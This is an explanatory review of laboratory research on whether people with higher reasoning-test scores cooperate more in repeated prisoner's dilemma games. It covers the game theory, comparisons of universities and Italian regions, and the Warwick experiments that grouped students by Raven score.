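# Cognitive ability and cooperation in repeated games

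## The games, the ability tests and what theory predicts

Economists and psychologists have used small laboratory games to study cooperation since the 1950s, and the prisoner's dilemma is one of the most common. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting than by cooperating, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Researchers trying to explain why people cooperate anyway have mostly studied the rules of the game or the players' attitudes to one another. A smaller, more recent literature covers how well the players reason. People who score higher on reasoning tests, especially when grouped together, often sustain more cooperation when the same two players meet repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. This advantage tends to shrink or disappear, and sometimes reverses, when the players meet only once or know the last round in advance.

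### One dilemma, three games

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs vary from one experiment to another. One set matters more than the rest here, because two of the main experiments on ability share it. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used it at the University of Warwick, where they grouped students by test score. The same three economists used it again at Heidelberg for *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022). They had borrowed it from Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution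 of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. The payoffs are in points, which the players exchange for money:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48 each | player 12, partner 50 |
| **Player defects** | player 50, partner 12 | 25 each |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 50 points instead of 48. If the partner defects, defecting earns 25 instead of 12. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect get 25 each when they could have had 48 each by cooperating. In this version, the gain from defecting on a cooperator (2 points) is smaller than the loss from cooperating with a defector (13 points).

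If the partners play the game only once (a one-shot game) and care only about their own points, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is their best choice.

In a finitely repeated game, both players know the number of rounds in advance. Game theory predicts that two rational players will defect in every round, even though each could punish a defection in the next one. Suppose there are ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so it is a one-shot game and both players defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they defect then too, because cooperating would not change what happens in round ten. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward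 induction.

The argument is valid, but it rests on much stronger assumptions than the one-shot argument does. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this too, and so on. Each must also keep that belief when play seems to refute it, for example after the partner has cooperated for eight rounds in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a slight doubt about the partner's rationality can make it sensible to cooperate early on. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that actual players learn to cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect from then on, and that they start defecting earlier as they gain experience.

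An indefinitely repeated game has no known last round. After each round, a random draw decides whether the match (all the rounds with one partner) continues, with continuation probability δ. A match lasts two rounds on average at δ = 0.5 and four at δ = 0.75. The expected number of rounds remaining is the same at every point in the match, so backward induction has no known last round to start from. Many papers call these games "infinitely repeated" because δ weights future payoffs as a discount factor would in a game that never ends. John Nash had already noticed this equivalence when he commented on a draft of Flood's report. A one-shot game is the case δ = 0.

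### Strategies, and when cooperation pays

A strategy in a repeated game is a plan for what to do after any possible sequence of earlier moves. Always Defect defects in every round. Grim Trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. Tit-for-Tat cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move. Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat are forms of conditional cooperation, since they cooperate only as long as the partner does. Always Cooperate never punishes defection. In their Heidelberg paper, Proto and colleagues rank Always Defect as the harshest of the four, followed by Grim Trigger, Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate.

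Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat look the same as long as both partners cooperate. They differ after a defection, which may be an implementation error, a move that departs by mistake from the strategy the player is following. One error between two Grim Trigger players ends cooperation permanently. Two Tit-for-Tat players take turns defecting, each punishing the other's last defection, until one of them errs again.

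When can two Grim Trigger players keep cooperating out of self-interest alone? If both stick to the plan, each earns 48 points a round for an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. A player who defects in the first round earns 50 instead of 48, and then 25 instead of 48 in every later round. Defecting therefore gains 2 points once and loses 23 points in each of the δ/(1 − δ) later rounds that the player can expect. Cooperation holds as long as

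2 ≤ 23 × δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/25 = 0.08.

In theory, players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 8 per cent. Below that, they can do no better than in a one-shot game. Swistak (2025) notes more generally in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that even indefinite games have only inefficient equilibria when players give the future very little weight.

This calculation assumes that the partner is a conditional cooperator, which no one in a laboratory can know. It is also an equilibrium for both players to play Always Defect, at every value of δ, because neither gains by cooperating alone. To judge which equilibrium a player should prepare for, economists use a test called risk dominance, borrowed from the study of coordination games. In the version used for repeated games, cooperation is risk dominant if Grim Trigger earns at least as much as Always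 Defect against a partner who is equally likely to play either. The table gives the points a player can expect from a whole match.

| Player's strategy and partner's strategy | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim Trigger against Grim Trigger | 96 | 192 |
| Always Defect against Grim Trigger | 75 | 125 |
| Grim Trigger against Always Defect | 37 | 87 |
| Always Defect against Always Defect | 50 | 100 |

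Against a partner who always defects, Grim Trigger earns 13 points fewer than Always Defect, however long the match, because it cooperates only in the first round. Against a conditional cooperator, it earns (25δ − 2)/(1 − δ) points more than Always Defect, which is 21 at δ = 0.5 and 67 at δ = 0.75. If the two types of partner are equally likely, Grim Trigger does at least as well on average when this gain is at least 13, which requires δ ≥ 15/38, or about 0.39. The comparison is the same for Tit-for-Tat, since it behaves identically to Grim Trigger against Always Defect.

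The same figures determine the share of conditional cooperators, p, that a player must expect to meet before cooperating becomes the better choice. The player breaks even when p times the gain equals (1 − p) times 13. This gives p = 13/80, about 16 per cent, at δ = 0.75 and p = 13/34, about 38 per cent, at δ = 0.5.

Several experiments use δ = 0.5 as their "short" game. Theory does not predict defection in this condition. Both thresholds, 0.08 and 0.39, lie below 0.5, so cooperation is still an equilibrium and still risk dominant. It is only less attractive than in the longer game, because the gain from cooperation is about a third as large and a player must be more than twice as confident that a stranger will cooperate before trying it.

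All these calculations assume that players care only about points and are risk neutral, although Dal Bó and Fréchette report that the usual degree of risk aversion would not alter their results. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016, in print 2018), gives general formulas for other payoffs. In these formulas, g is the temptation and ℓ is the lone cooperator's loss, each divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is 23 points here. The equilibrium threshold is g/(1 + g) and the risk-dominance threshold is (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). With g = 2/23 and ℓ = 13/23, the thresholds are 0.08 and 0.39.

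### What people do on average

For the survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data of 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Cooperation rises with δ, but only slightly in the first match of a session and much more once people have gained experience. In a statistical model they fitted to the data, raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 for one set of payoffs increased predicted first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first match, and from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. This probably explains why experimenters before about 2000, whose participants played a single match under each condition, found that the prospect of future rounds had a disappointingly small effect. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó let people play several matches and found effects close to what theory predicts.

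The 2011 experiment shows the same learning with exactly the payoffs given above. In the opening round of the first match, 57 per cent of the students cooperated at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75. Over all matches and rounds, 35 per cent of choices were cooperative at δ = 0.5 and 76 per cent at δ = 0.75. Confusion about the odds is unlikely to explain the slow start. Participants in an earlier study were asked how long a match would last, and their guesses averaged 1.96 rounds at δ = 0.5 and 3.81 at δ = 0.75, against true values of 2 and 4.

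The thresholds help predict cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that, by the seventh match, 14 per cent of participants opened with cooperation in games where it could not be an equilibrium, and 49 per cent did so where it could. The figures were 16 per cent where cooperation was not risk dominant and 56 per cent where it was. But cooperation varied widely among the games where it was risk dominant. Two of these games had the same δ of 0.875, yet one reached a very high rate of cooperation and the other a low one. The lone cooperator's loss, on the survey's scale, was about ten times as large in the game with little cooperation. High cooperation appeared only where the break-even share was small.

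In the 2011 experiment, 57 per cent of students cooperated at the start, well above the 38 per cent needed at δ = 0.5, yet cooperation declined. Perhaps some of those cooperators were trying things out and had no conditional strategy in mind. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko say it is still unclear exactly what determines cooperation in these games.

Always Defect, Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat together accounted for most of the play in 15 of the 17 conditions for which the survey has estimates. Players were 12 percentage points more likely to open a match with cooperation if their partner in the previous match, usually a different person, had done so. This is what one would expect if players were gradually revising their estimates of the share of cooperators in the room.

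In the 2016 draft of their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette list intelligence, altruism, patience and gender among the personal traits with no robust effect on cooperation where cooperation can be an equilibrium. But they had only one study on intelligence, an early version of the Warwick experiment, and it did find a difference at the higher δ.

### What the ability tests measure

Most of the experiments on ability use a Raven test. Each item shows a three-by-three grid of images with the bottom right one missing, and test takers pick the image that completes the pattern. At Heidelberg, students chose among eight options and had 30 minutes for 36 items of increasing difficulty. *Behavioral change and cognitive ability in repeated prisoner's dilemma game experiments* (Kawamura, Miura and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as a non-verbal estimate of fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve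 new problems without relying on background knowledge. That makes it a reasonable choice for studying a game that most participants have never seen.

A Raven score also depends on how hard the taker tries. Proto and colleagues cite evidence that paying for correct answers slightly raises the scores of people of above-average intelligence. They paid one euro for each correct answer on three randomly chosen items, to keep differences in motivation small. Kawamura and colleagues, who tested Japanese adults from the general population, paid nothing for the test and used 16 items in about ten minutes. People who put little effort into the test may also put little thought into the game, in which case the score would partly measure effort. Both teams divided their participants at the median, so "high ability" means the upper half of a study's own sample, and a low scorer at a selective university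 might well count as a high scorer elsewhere.

Two other measures used in this literature are the SAT and the Cognitive Reflection Test. The SAT is an admission test for American universities that covers reading, writing and mathematics. Scores on it reflect schooling as well as reasoning, and researchers who have only a university's average don't know how the individual players scored. The Cognitive Reflection Test originally had three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The test measures whether people check their first impulse, but also, to some extent, their skill at arithmetic. Kawamura and colleagues note that scores on it also predict people's attitudes to risk and to waiting, either of which could plausibly affect play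 in a repeated game.

These tests can tell us at most about strategic competence, the skill of finding and carrying out the behaviour that best serves one's goals in a game. They don't test whether someone is kind, fair or honest. A person may have a lot of strategic competence but little cooperative disposition, meaning a willingness to benefit others or keep to fair terms even when it is against their own interest, or the reverse.

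### Two predictions about ability

One view of how strategic competence affects cooperation treats a game as a reasoning problem like any other. More able people make fewer mistakes, so their play should be closer to the equilibrium that theory derives for selfish players. Decent evidence supports this in games with a single equilibrium. In the "beauty contest", everyone names a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is two thirds, the only equilibrium is for everyone to name the lowest number allowed. In studies that Kawamura and colleagues review, more able players name numbers closer to the equilibrium. They also cite several experiments in which more able people gave away less when they could divide a sum of money as they pleased, though one study found no such relation.

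In the Warwick paper, Proto and colleagues set out the prediction that people with higher cognitive ability play closer to equilibrium, and explain why it is of limited use. It fails in some games that people play only once. In one experiment, a first player could send money to a second and hope for some in return. People with higher IQ scores sent more, although the selfish equilibrium is to send nothing. The larger difficulty is that repeated games usually have many equilibria. Two players who always defect and two who always cooperate may both be in equilibrium, so "closer to equilibrium" does not predict whether players will cooperate.

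The rival prediction is that ability helps people reach the better of several equilibria. Proto and colleagues suggest two ways this might happen. More able players may think of more strategies and choose a more profitable one. For example, a plan that punishes for a few rounds and then forgives is harder to devise than Always Defect. More able players may also carry out their chosen strategy more reliably. Here Proto and colleagues draw on psychological research on "goal neglect", in which people fail to apply a rule they can state. In the task they describe, participants see pairs of characters and read out any letter on the right, but must switch to the left when a minus sign appears. Those with lower intelligence scores more often ignored the sign. Similarly, a player who intends to keep cooperating might neglect that plan on seeing that defection would earn 50 points instead of 48.

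In a one-shot game the two predictions are the same. There is only one equilibrium, so moving closer to equilibrium and reaching the best available equilibrium both mean defecting. The same is true of a game with a known end, provided the players reason all the way back from the last round. Finding that high scorers defect more in such games therefore does not distinguish between the predictions.

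The two predictions can differ once the game is indefinite and δ is above 0.08. A reader who takes the selfish equilibrium to mean Always Defect would expect able players to defect more, whereas the better-equilibrium prediction has them cooperating more, for selfish reasons. At δ = 0.75, a player needs to expect only one in six of the others to be conditional cooperators for cooperating to earn more. At δ = 0.5, mutual cooperation is still the better equilibrium, but a player who expects fewer than 38 per cent of the others to be conditional cooperators earns more by defecting. The effect of ability on cooperation in this shorter game therefore depends on the share of conditional cooperators that players expect, although the better-equilibrium prediction in its simplest form would have able players cooperating more here too.

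## Universities and regions compared

Some of the best-known evidence that ability helps people reach the better equilibrium compares whole universities, although the idea is about how individuals reason. Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, published that comparison in 2008 as *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* Other economists have compared cooperation in the north and south of Italy. Averages for large groups are easy to collect, but they are hard to interpret because groups that differ in ability usually differ in many other ways.

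### Average SAT scores and cooperation

Jones took up the question in 2005. He had no laboratory, he recalled in 2012 on the economics website Econlib, so he gathered every prisoner's dilemma study he could find. He compared 36 repeated-game experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003, using each university's average SAT score as a proxy for the players' ability. He also recorded whether the university was private and whether the students played for cash, since either might affect cooperation independently of ability.

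Cooperation was 5 to 8 percentage points higher for every 100 points in a university's average SAT score. At that rate, two universities with averages 300 points apart would differ by 15 to 24 percentage points in cooperation, roughly half the effect of raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment.

A university's average SAT score is only a rough measure of the cognitive ability of the students in an experiment. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014), in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, cite a correlation of 0.48 between people's SAT scores and their scores on a difficult version of the Raven test, so either score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The students who sign up for an experiment may also be unlike the rest of their university. But random errors of this kind usually weaken a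 correlation, so they are not a good reason to dismiss the result, and they are a smaller problem than working out what the correlation means.

### What a university average can hide

Suppose that a student's rate of cooperation depends on the student's own score, s, and also on something that everyone at the university shares and that rises with the university's average score, S:

cooperation = a + b·s + g·S

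If we average this over all the students at a university, s becomes S, and the equation becomes a + (b + g)·S. A comparison of universities therefore measures b + g. Measuring b, the difference that a student's own ability makes, requires comparing students within the same university. If b + g is 6 points per 100 SAT points, b might be 6 and g zero, or b zero and g 6. More able students might even cooperate less than their classmates, with b at −2 and g at 8. Treating b + g as if it were b is what social scientists call the ecological fallacy.

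The little evidence from within single universities suggests that b is small. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe a 2012 study by M. Jones, who had students play a more complicated repeated dilemma with three possible moves and compared their choices with their scores on the ACT, another American admission test. The top sixth of scorers seemed to cooperate more and the bottom sixth less, but the typical version of the analysis found no relationship. In Al-Ubaydli and colleagues' own ten-round game, a pair's average Raven score predicted joint cooperation, but a player's own score did not predict that player's choices.

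Garett Jones's title is about groups, so a small b does not refute him. Both players must cooperate for cooperation to last. If abler students are more reliable conditional cooperators, everyone at a selective university benefits from having abler partners, and g is a real effect of ability. However, g also includes the effects of every other difference between selective universities and the rest.

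Students at selective universities also tend to come from richer families, so a few dollars may tempt them less. Jones's data on private universities and cash payments are only a rough test of this, because public universities vary a great deal too. Some evidence suggests that income matters little. *Was Banfield right?* (Aassve, Conzo and Mattioli, 2021) reports a nationwide online experiment in which Italians with twice the income of otherwise similar people sent a stranger only about 5 cents more out of 10 euros.

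Differences in laboratory experience are harder to dismiss. People respond much more to δ once they have played several matches, so beginners and experienced players can produce different results in the same game. If experience also carries over from one experiment to the next, results from a university with a busy laboratory will differ from results at one without, even if their students have the same SAT scores. Game length could also create a false correlation if researchers at selective universities happened to run longer games. They have no obvious reason to do so, but with only 36 experiments it could happen by chance.

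Shared identity is another possible confounder. Students at a prestigious university may feel closer to one another or expect better of one another. Either would raise cooperation even if ability made no difference, and neither has much to do with cash payments. Statistical controls cannot help much. If prestige and average SAT score had a correlation of 0.8, including both in a regression would widen the margin of error on the SAT estimate by about two thirds (1/√(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1.67), and with only 36 experiments the estimate is already imprecise. At Warwick, Proto and colleagues avoided most of these problems by dividing the students of one university into groups that differed in test scores but were otherwise very similar.

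### Patience and perceptiveness

Jones's explanation starts from the individual player. In a popular essay, he claims that people with higher IQs are more perceptive, meaning that they grasp sooner what game they are in and what they would give up and gain by cooperating. He also claims that they are more patient, and so give more weight to the long-run gains from cooperating.

In theory, impatience should make cooperation less attractive. If a player values a payment one round from now at a fraction d of the same payment today, the player should weight the next round by δ × d, where δ is the probability that there is another round. A perfectly patient player would weight it by δ alone, so impatience has the same effect as shortening the expected game.

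In most experiments, however, the rounds are at most minutes apart and the experimenter pays for all of them together at the end. Kim (2017) points out in *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics* that time preferences should then be irrelevant, because no round pays out later than any other. Paying after each round would make little difference. The students Kim tested at Brown University valued a payment at about 90 per cent of what it would be worth to them a week earlier. At that rate, a one-minute delay reduces a payment's value by about a thousandth of one per cent, which lowers a δ of 0.75 to 0.74999.

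Kim therefore designed an experiment with real delays between payments. In a single laboratory session, 226 students played 20 matches at δ = 0.75. Mutual cooperation earned each player $4 and mutual defection $2, while a lone defector earned $5 and a lone cooperator $1. Kim paid students for one randomly chosen match, with payments for successive rounds a week apart for some students and a month apart for others. Over all matches, students cooperated in the opening round 83 per cent of the time with weekly payment and 71 per cent with monthly payment. This difference emerged only after the first match, in which students with monthly payment cooperated slightly more. Counting all rounds, the cooperation rates were 72 and 63 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance.

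A third group received monthly payments but had to wait a month for the first one. They cooperated in the first round 83 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the time in their last match, compared with 68 per cent for students whose first payment came the same day. Kim attributes this to present bias, an extra preference for money available immediately. With the first payment delayed, defecting brought no immediate reward. The experiment later appeared in Kim (2023), *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*.

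Impatience can reduce cooperation when people have to wait for their money, but the effect of weekly payment is oddly large. The students' average d was 0.90 for a week and 0.87 for a month, which makes the weight on the next round 0.68 or 0.65. With these payoffs, cooperating in the first round is the better choice for a player who expects at least 24 per cent of the others to be conditional cooperators in the weekly game, or 26 per cent in the monthly one. A two-point difference in this threshold should not add 12 points to cooperation. Perhaps the later payments felt less real to students who would have to wait months for them, and Kim's questions about money did not detect this.

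Attempts to predict cooperation from a person's own patience have been less successful. In another of Kim's experiments, online workers played one round a week. Those with more present bias cooperated less, but cooperation was unrelated to how heavily people otherwise discounted later payments. Kim also cites a 2016 study by Davis and colleagues, who found no robust link between patience and cooperation in ordinary laboratory games.

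The George Mason experiment that Jones ran with Al-Ubaydli and Weel tested whether patience explains why abler people cooperate more, which would require ability to go with patience and patience with cooperation. Students made 20 choices between $10 the next day and a larger sum, from $10.50 to $20, a week later, and the researchers measured patience by how often they chose to wait. The correlation between patience and Raven score was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero, although Al-Ubaydli and colleagues say that ability and patience do go together in most samples. Patience also did not predict cooperation, either for individuals or for pairs. It seemed to matter only when one player had cooperated and the other had defected in the first round. More patient players were then more likely to switch to what their partner had just done, but this finding rests on fewer than 40 players in each position.

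Perceptiveness has better support. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Burnham and colleagues, a beauty contest in which the target was half the average number. The average was 34, so the best answer was 17. Players in the top 20% by IQ chose numbers averaging between 18 and 20, while those in the bottom 30% chose about 45. The high scorers came close to the best answer by predicting what the other players would choose, which is a different skill from working out that the equilibrium is zero. In a repeated dilemma, the same skill would help a player judge how many of the others are conditional cooperators. It would not always lead to cooperation, since a perceptive player among defectors should defect.

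### Northern and southern Italy

Research on Italy, where the south has long been much poorer than the north, also centres on expectations about other people. In 1958 the political scientist Edward Banfield blamed southern poverty on what he called amoral familism, a concern for one's immediate family and nobody else. In *Amoral Familism, Social Capital, or Trust?*, Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues (2016) tested this idea experimentally. They took a mobile laboratory to two northern cities, Cuneo and Faenza, and two southern ones, Crotone and Ragusa, and recruited 618 people who matched the Italian population in age, sex and kind of employment. All of them had to be natives of the county, and the experimenters told them that everyone else in the room was too.

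More than half of the participants played a public goods game. Four people each had 20 units and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Contributors got back only half of each unit they put in, so a player always earned more by keeping everything, just as a player always earns more by defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The other participants played a trust game, in which one player could send money to two others and lost it all if neither returned any. Both games ran for several rounds, but the groups changed each time. Players could not count on meeting the same partners again, so these were not repeated games of the kind Jones had studied.

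Northerners contributed 9.4 units on average and southerners 8.2. In the trust game, northerners sent money 47.5 per cent of the time and southerners 36.4 per cent. Although the averages differed clearly, region accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the variation among individuals in contributions and 2.6 per cent in trust, so where a person lived was a poor predictor of how they would play.

The results did not support Banfield's explanation. About 26 per cent of participants in both north and south put themselves first or showed only weak concern for others when they divided money between themselves and two people who could not respond. Differences in these choices explained less than 1 per cent of the gap in trust. Neither attitudes to risk, measured with lotteries, nor the usual indicators of civic life (voter turnout, blood donation and the number of voluntary associations) explained the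 gap. Cuneo and Ragusa were the most similar of the four on these indicators but differed most in cooperation.

In *At the Root of the North-South Cooperation Gap in Italy*, Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues (2019) tested whether southerners are less willing to return cooperation or only less likely to expect it. They recruited students at the University of Bologna who were born in the north or the south. In a public goods game, 134 of them stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About 62 per cent of the northerners and 70 per cent of the southerners were conditional cooperators, and the two groups responded to others' contributions in much the same way.

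Another 290 students then guessed how much people had contributed in two of the original cities. On average they guessed 10.0 units for Cuneo and 8.9 for Crotone, and students from the south were as pessimistic about the south as students from the north were. Among conditional cooperators, such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because low expectations reduce contributions and low contributions confirm the expectations. The students in the first experiment gave about half a unit more for each extra unit they were told others would give. If southerners expect 1.1 units less from their neighbours, this alone would lower their contributions by about 0.55 units, a little under half of the 1.2-unit gap in the cities. This is only a rough estimate, because the games and the participants differed.

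Southerners also seemed more averse to betrayal. Before trusting, they required a chance of repayment 13 percentage points higher when a person would decide the outcome than when chance would. For northerners the difference was 3 points. The samples were too small for the gap between these figures to establish a regional difference.

These results don't show how much of the gap reflects cognitive ability. The 2016 paper reports no ability test. Its closest measure is a record of who had trouble with the comprehension questions. Those people contributed slightly more than others, though the difference could be due to chance. Controlling for comprehension, age, sex, occupation and signs of family wealth reduced the gap only from 1.21 to 1.16 units. Marco Casari, who led the research, said in Science|Business' *Seeking new answers to an old issue* that differences in "human capital" were not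 the cause, but these measures can't establish that. The Bologna students did answer the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test and two Raven-style puzzles, but Bigoni and colleagues used the scores only as controls and gave no separate estimates of their effect. The main findings held with these controls included, but a sample of students from one university is poorly suited to detecting a difference in ability between two populations.

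The gap may depend on what people know about their partners. Aassve and colleagues gave 1,015 Italians similar games online in 2017 without telling them where their partners came from. Contributions to the common pot differed by only 4 cents out of 10 euros between southerners and people in the north-west. Southerners also sent as much money to strangers, and gave as much when no return was possible. The only clear difference was that southerners returned less of a stranger's money than people in the north-west, but so did people in the north-east and the centre. People in Sicily and Sardinia did not return less, although the Sicilian city of Ragusa had been the least cooperative of the four cities in the earlier experiment.

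Two explanations of the disagreement are plausible. The online participants were better educated than Italians as a whole, which may have hidden a real gap. Thirty-two per cent had a degree, against 16.5 per cent of Italians, and 9 per cent had left education without a high school diploma, against 41 per cent. Aassve and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the earlier experiments measured how people treat others from their own area. This fits the Bologna students' guesses, since southerners who expect little of other southerners have no reason to hold back with a partner who might come from anywhere.

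The same mechanism could affect Jones's data. Students in a university laboratory know they are playing with fellow students. If those at selective universities expect more cooperation from one another, they will get more of it, even if they are no kinder and no better at reasoning about the game than students elsewhere.

### From universities to nations

In the Econlib post, Jones extended his study's findings to whole countries. He noted that countries differ in their average scores on IQ tests and on school tests of mathematics and science. He argued that if the link between a group's cognitive skills and its trustworthiness holds across countries as it does within them, countries with higher scores should have economic institutions that are better at producing gains for everyone. They should also have less rent-seeking, meaning efforts to capture wealth that others have created.

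A comparison of universities cannot separate ability from wealth, expectations and shared identity, and countries differ in all of these and in their laws and history. The data for countries are also worse. The best-known tables of national IQ, which Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen began publishing in 2002, combine different tests from different decades. Many of the figures for poor countries come from small or unrepresentative samples, and where there were no tests, Lynn and Vanhanen used scores from neighbouring countries. School tests have better samples, but their results depend on schooling, which richer countries can more easily provide. Jones wrote that public health measures could raise cognitive skills around the world. If so, prosperity may be a cause of higher test scores as well as a result. A reader of his post objected that Sweden and Italy have about the same average IQ, so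 trust must be able to vary independently of IQ.

More cooperation is not always good for a country. One of Jones's examples of a prisoner's dilemma is two firms that can either divide the car market or fight a price war. If their managers are clever and patient enough to cooperate, customers pay more for cars.

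## Warwick: students grouped by test score

Sorting students at one university by test score and having each group play the same game is a fairer test of ability than comparing universities or regions. Proto and colleagues did this between 2013 and 2016, almost entirely at Warwick, and published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019. Of the 792 students who took part, 130 were in the main comparison, between high-scoring and low-scoring groups in the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.75. The others played at δ = 0.5, in groups of mixed ability, in groups sorted by personality, or in different games.

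### Two visits to the laboratory

Each student came to the laboratory twice, a day or so apart. On the first visit they took a Raven test of 30 items, with 30 seconds for each, and earned £1 for every correct answer on three randomly chosen items. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, and most of them chose between lotteries to measure their attitude to risk. The researchers then split the students at the median Raven score, and the two halves came back for separate sessions.

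On the second visit, the students in the main comparison played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, with each point worth 0.4 pence. After each match, the computer paired each player with another anonymous person in the room. Play lasted 45 minutes in most sessions and 30 minutes in some of the earliest.

The players did not know how the researchers had formed the sessions. Of the roughly 100 players asked afterwards, only one or two mentioned intelligence, and many thought the allocation was random. In two extra sessions, players learned their own score and the session's average, which made no obvious difference to cooperation.

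At δ = 0.75, the high-score groups averaged 20.1 correct answers and the low-score groups 14.4. The two sets of groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, personality, attitude to risk or cultural background. The first pair of sessions was less well matched, because economics students made up 57 per cent of the high-score session and 25 per cent of the low-score one. Some of them may have come across the repeated prisoner's dilemma in lectures. Proto and colleagues excluded economics students from the later sessions at Warwick, and the same pattern appeared.

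### Cooperation when the future is long

The two groups cooperated at similar rates over the first five matches. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-score sessions, while in the low-score sessions it ended at about 40 per cent. High scorers earned an average of 38.5 points a round and low scorers 33.2. High scorers also decided faster, so they played more rounds (116 against 80) and earned more money from the game (about £18.70 against £10.70).

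These results are less certain than results from 130 independent players would be, because students in the same session affected one another. The 130 students amount to eight groups, or four pairs of sessions. The gap appeared in all four pairs, though more weakly in one where a very slow player delayed everyone. If ability made no difference, the high-score session would come out ahead in all four pairs one time in sixteen. Chance differences in match length do not explain the gap, because longer matches generally went with more cooperation and the low-score sessions had longer matches early on. Their first five matches lasted 3.6 rounds on average, compared with 2.3 in the high-score sessions.

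Proto and colleagues could also separate the effect of a player's own score from the effect of the group's, which a comparison of universities cannot do. They compared 526 players from all the prisoner's dilemma treatments with others in the same session. Moving from the bottom to the top of the score scale was associated with 31 percentage points more cooperation. In the equation used earlier for universities, b, the effect of a student's own ability, is therefore well above zero.

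To measure the effect of the group, the researchers ran eight sessions in which 110 students of mixed ability played together. In these sessions, cooperation rose among both the upper and lower halves of scorers, and the upper half cooperated more throughout. Over the first 12 matches, the cooperation rate was 14 percentage points lower in the low-score sessions than in the mixed ones, while the high-score sessions did not differ significantly. Students with the same score earned about 3 fewer points per round in low-score sessions than in mixed ones.

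Low scorers therefore gained from having abler partners, and high scorers did not detectably lose from mixing. It seems unlikely that the abler players exploited the others, because the earnings of the two halves converged towards the end. Proto and colleagues suggest that the high scorers were teaching the others to cooperate. The researchers later studied mixed groups more closely in Heidelberg.

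### Cooperation when the future is short

Another 110 students played the same game at δ = 0.5. In all four low-score sessions, cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to very low levels. It was also low in most of the high-score sessions, but in one it rose until nearly everyone was cooperating. Proto and colleagues treat this session as an anomaly. Without it, the two groups cooperated at similar rates.

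Leaving out one of only four high-score sessions because of its result is hard to justify. The result is also plausible in theory, since at δ = 0.5 cooperating earns more than defecting once about 38 per cent of the others are conditional cooperators. The unusual session had ten players, the fewest of the sixteen sessions in which students grouped by score played the prisoner's dilemma, so four conditional cooperators among a player's nine possible partners were enough. A few cooperators who happened to be in the same session could have produced this result. With all four sessions included, high scorers earned 31.3 points a round and low scorers 28.9, a gap less than half as large as the one at δ = 0.75.

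Whether high scorers cooperated depended on the circumstances. In the last five matches of the shorter game (δ = 0.5), an estimated 60 per cent of them were playing Always Defect, compared with 4 per cent at δ = 0.75.

### Motives and personality

High scorers don't seem to have been kinder than low scorers, or to have cared more about doing right. In the later sessions, Proto and colleagues asked players whether they had cooperated because "I feel that is the right thing to do" or because "It makes me feel nice". The two groups' answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.74 and p = 0.24). These answers are weak evidence, because players were explaining their own motives after the event, and the two groups had just had quite different experiences of their fellow players. But high and low scorers also cooperated about equally often in the first round of the session, before they had any such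 experience.

Sorting students by personality did not produce a lasting gap in cooperation like the one from sorting them by test score, which suggests that kindness did not sustain cooperation. Proto and colleagues divided 114 students by agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism, trust and readiness to cooperate. The more agreeable groups began about 10 percentage points ahead, but the lead faded. In the first five matches, an estimated 33 per cent of the agreeable players and 41 per cent of the others were playing Always Defect. By the last five, the figures were 13 and 12 per cent, as the less agreeable students had learned that cooperating was to their advantage. The main graph leaves out one agreeable session in which cooperation collapsed early, so it may make the agreeable groups look a little better than they were.

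Among the 122 students grouped by conscientiousness, the more conscientious groups cooperated less from the first round onwards. This result was less expected, because conscientious people are orderly, dutiful and self-disciplined, and might be expected to stick to a cooperative plan. Over the session, the less conscientious groups had a cooperation rate at least 15 percentage points higher and earned about 4 points more a round.

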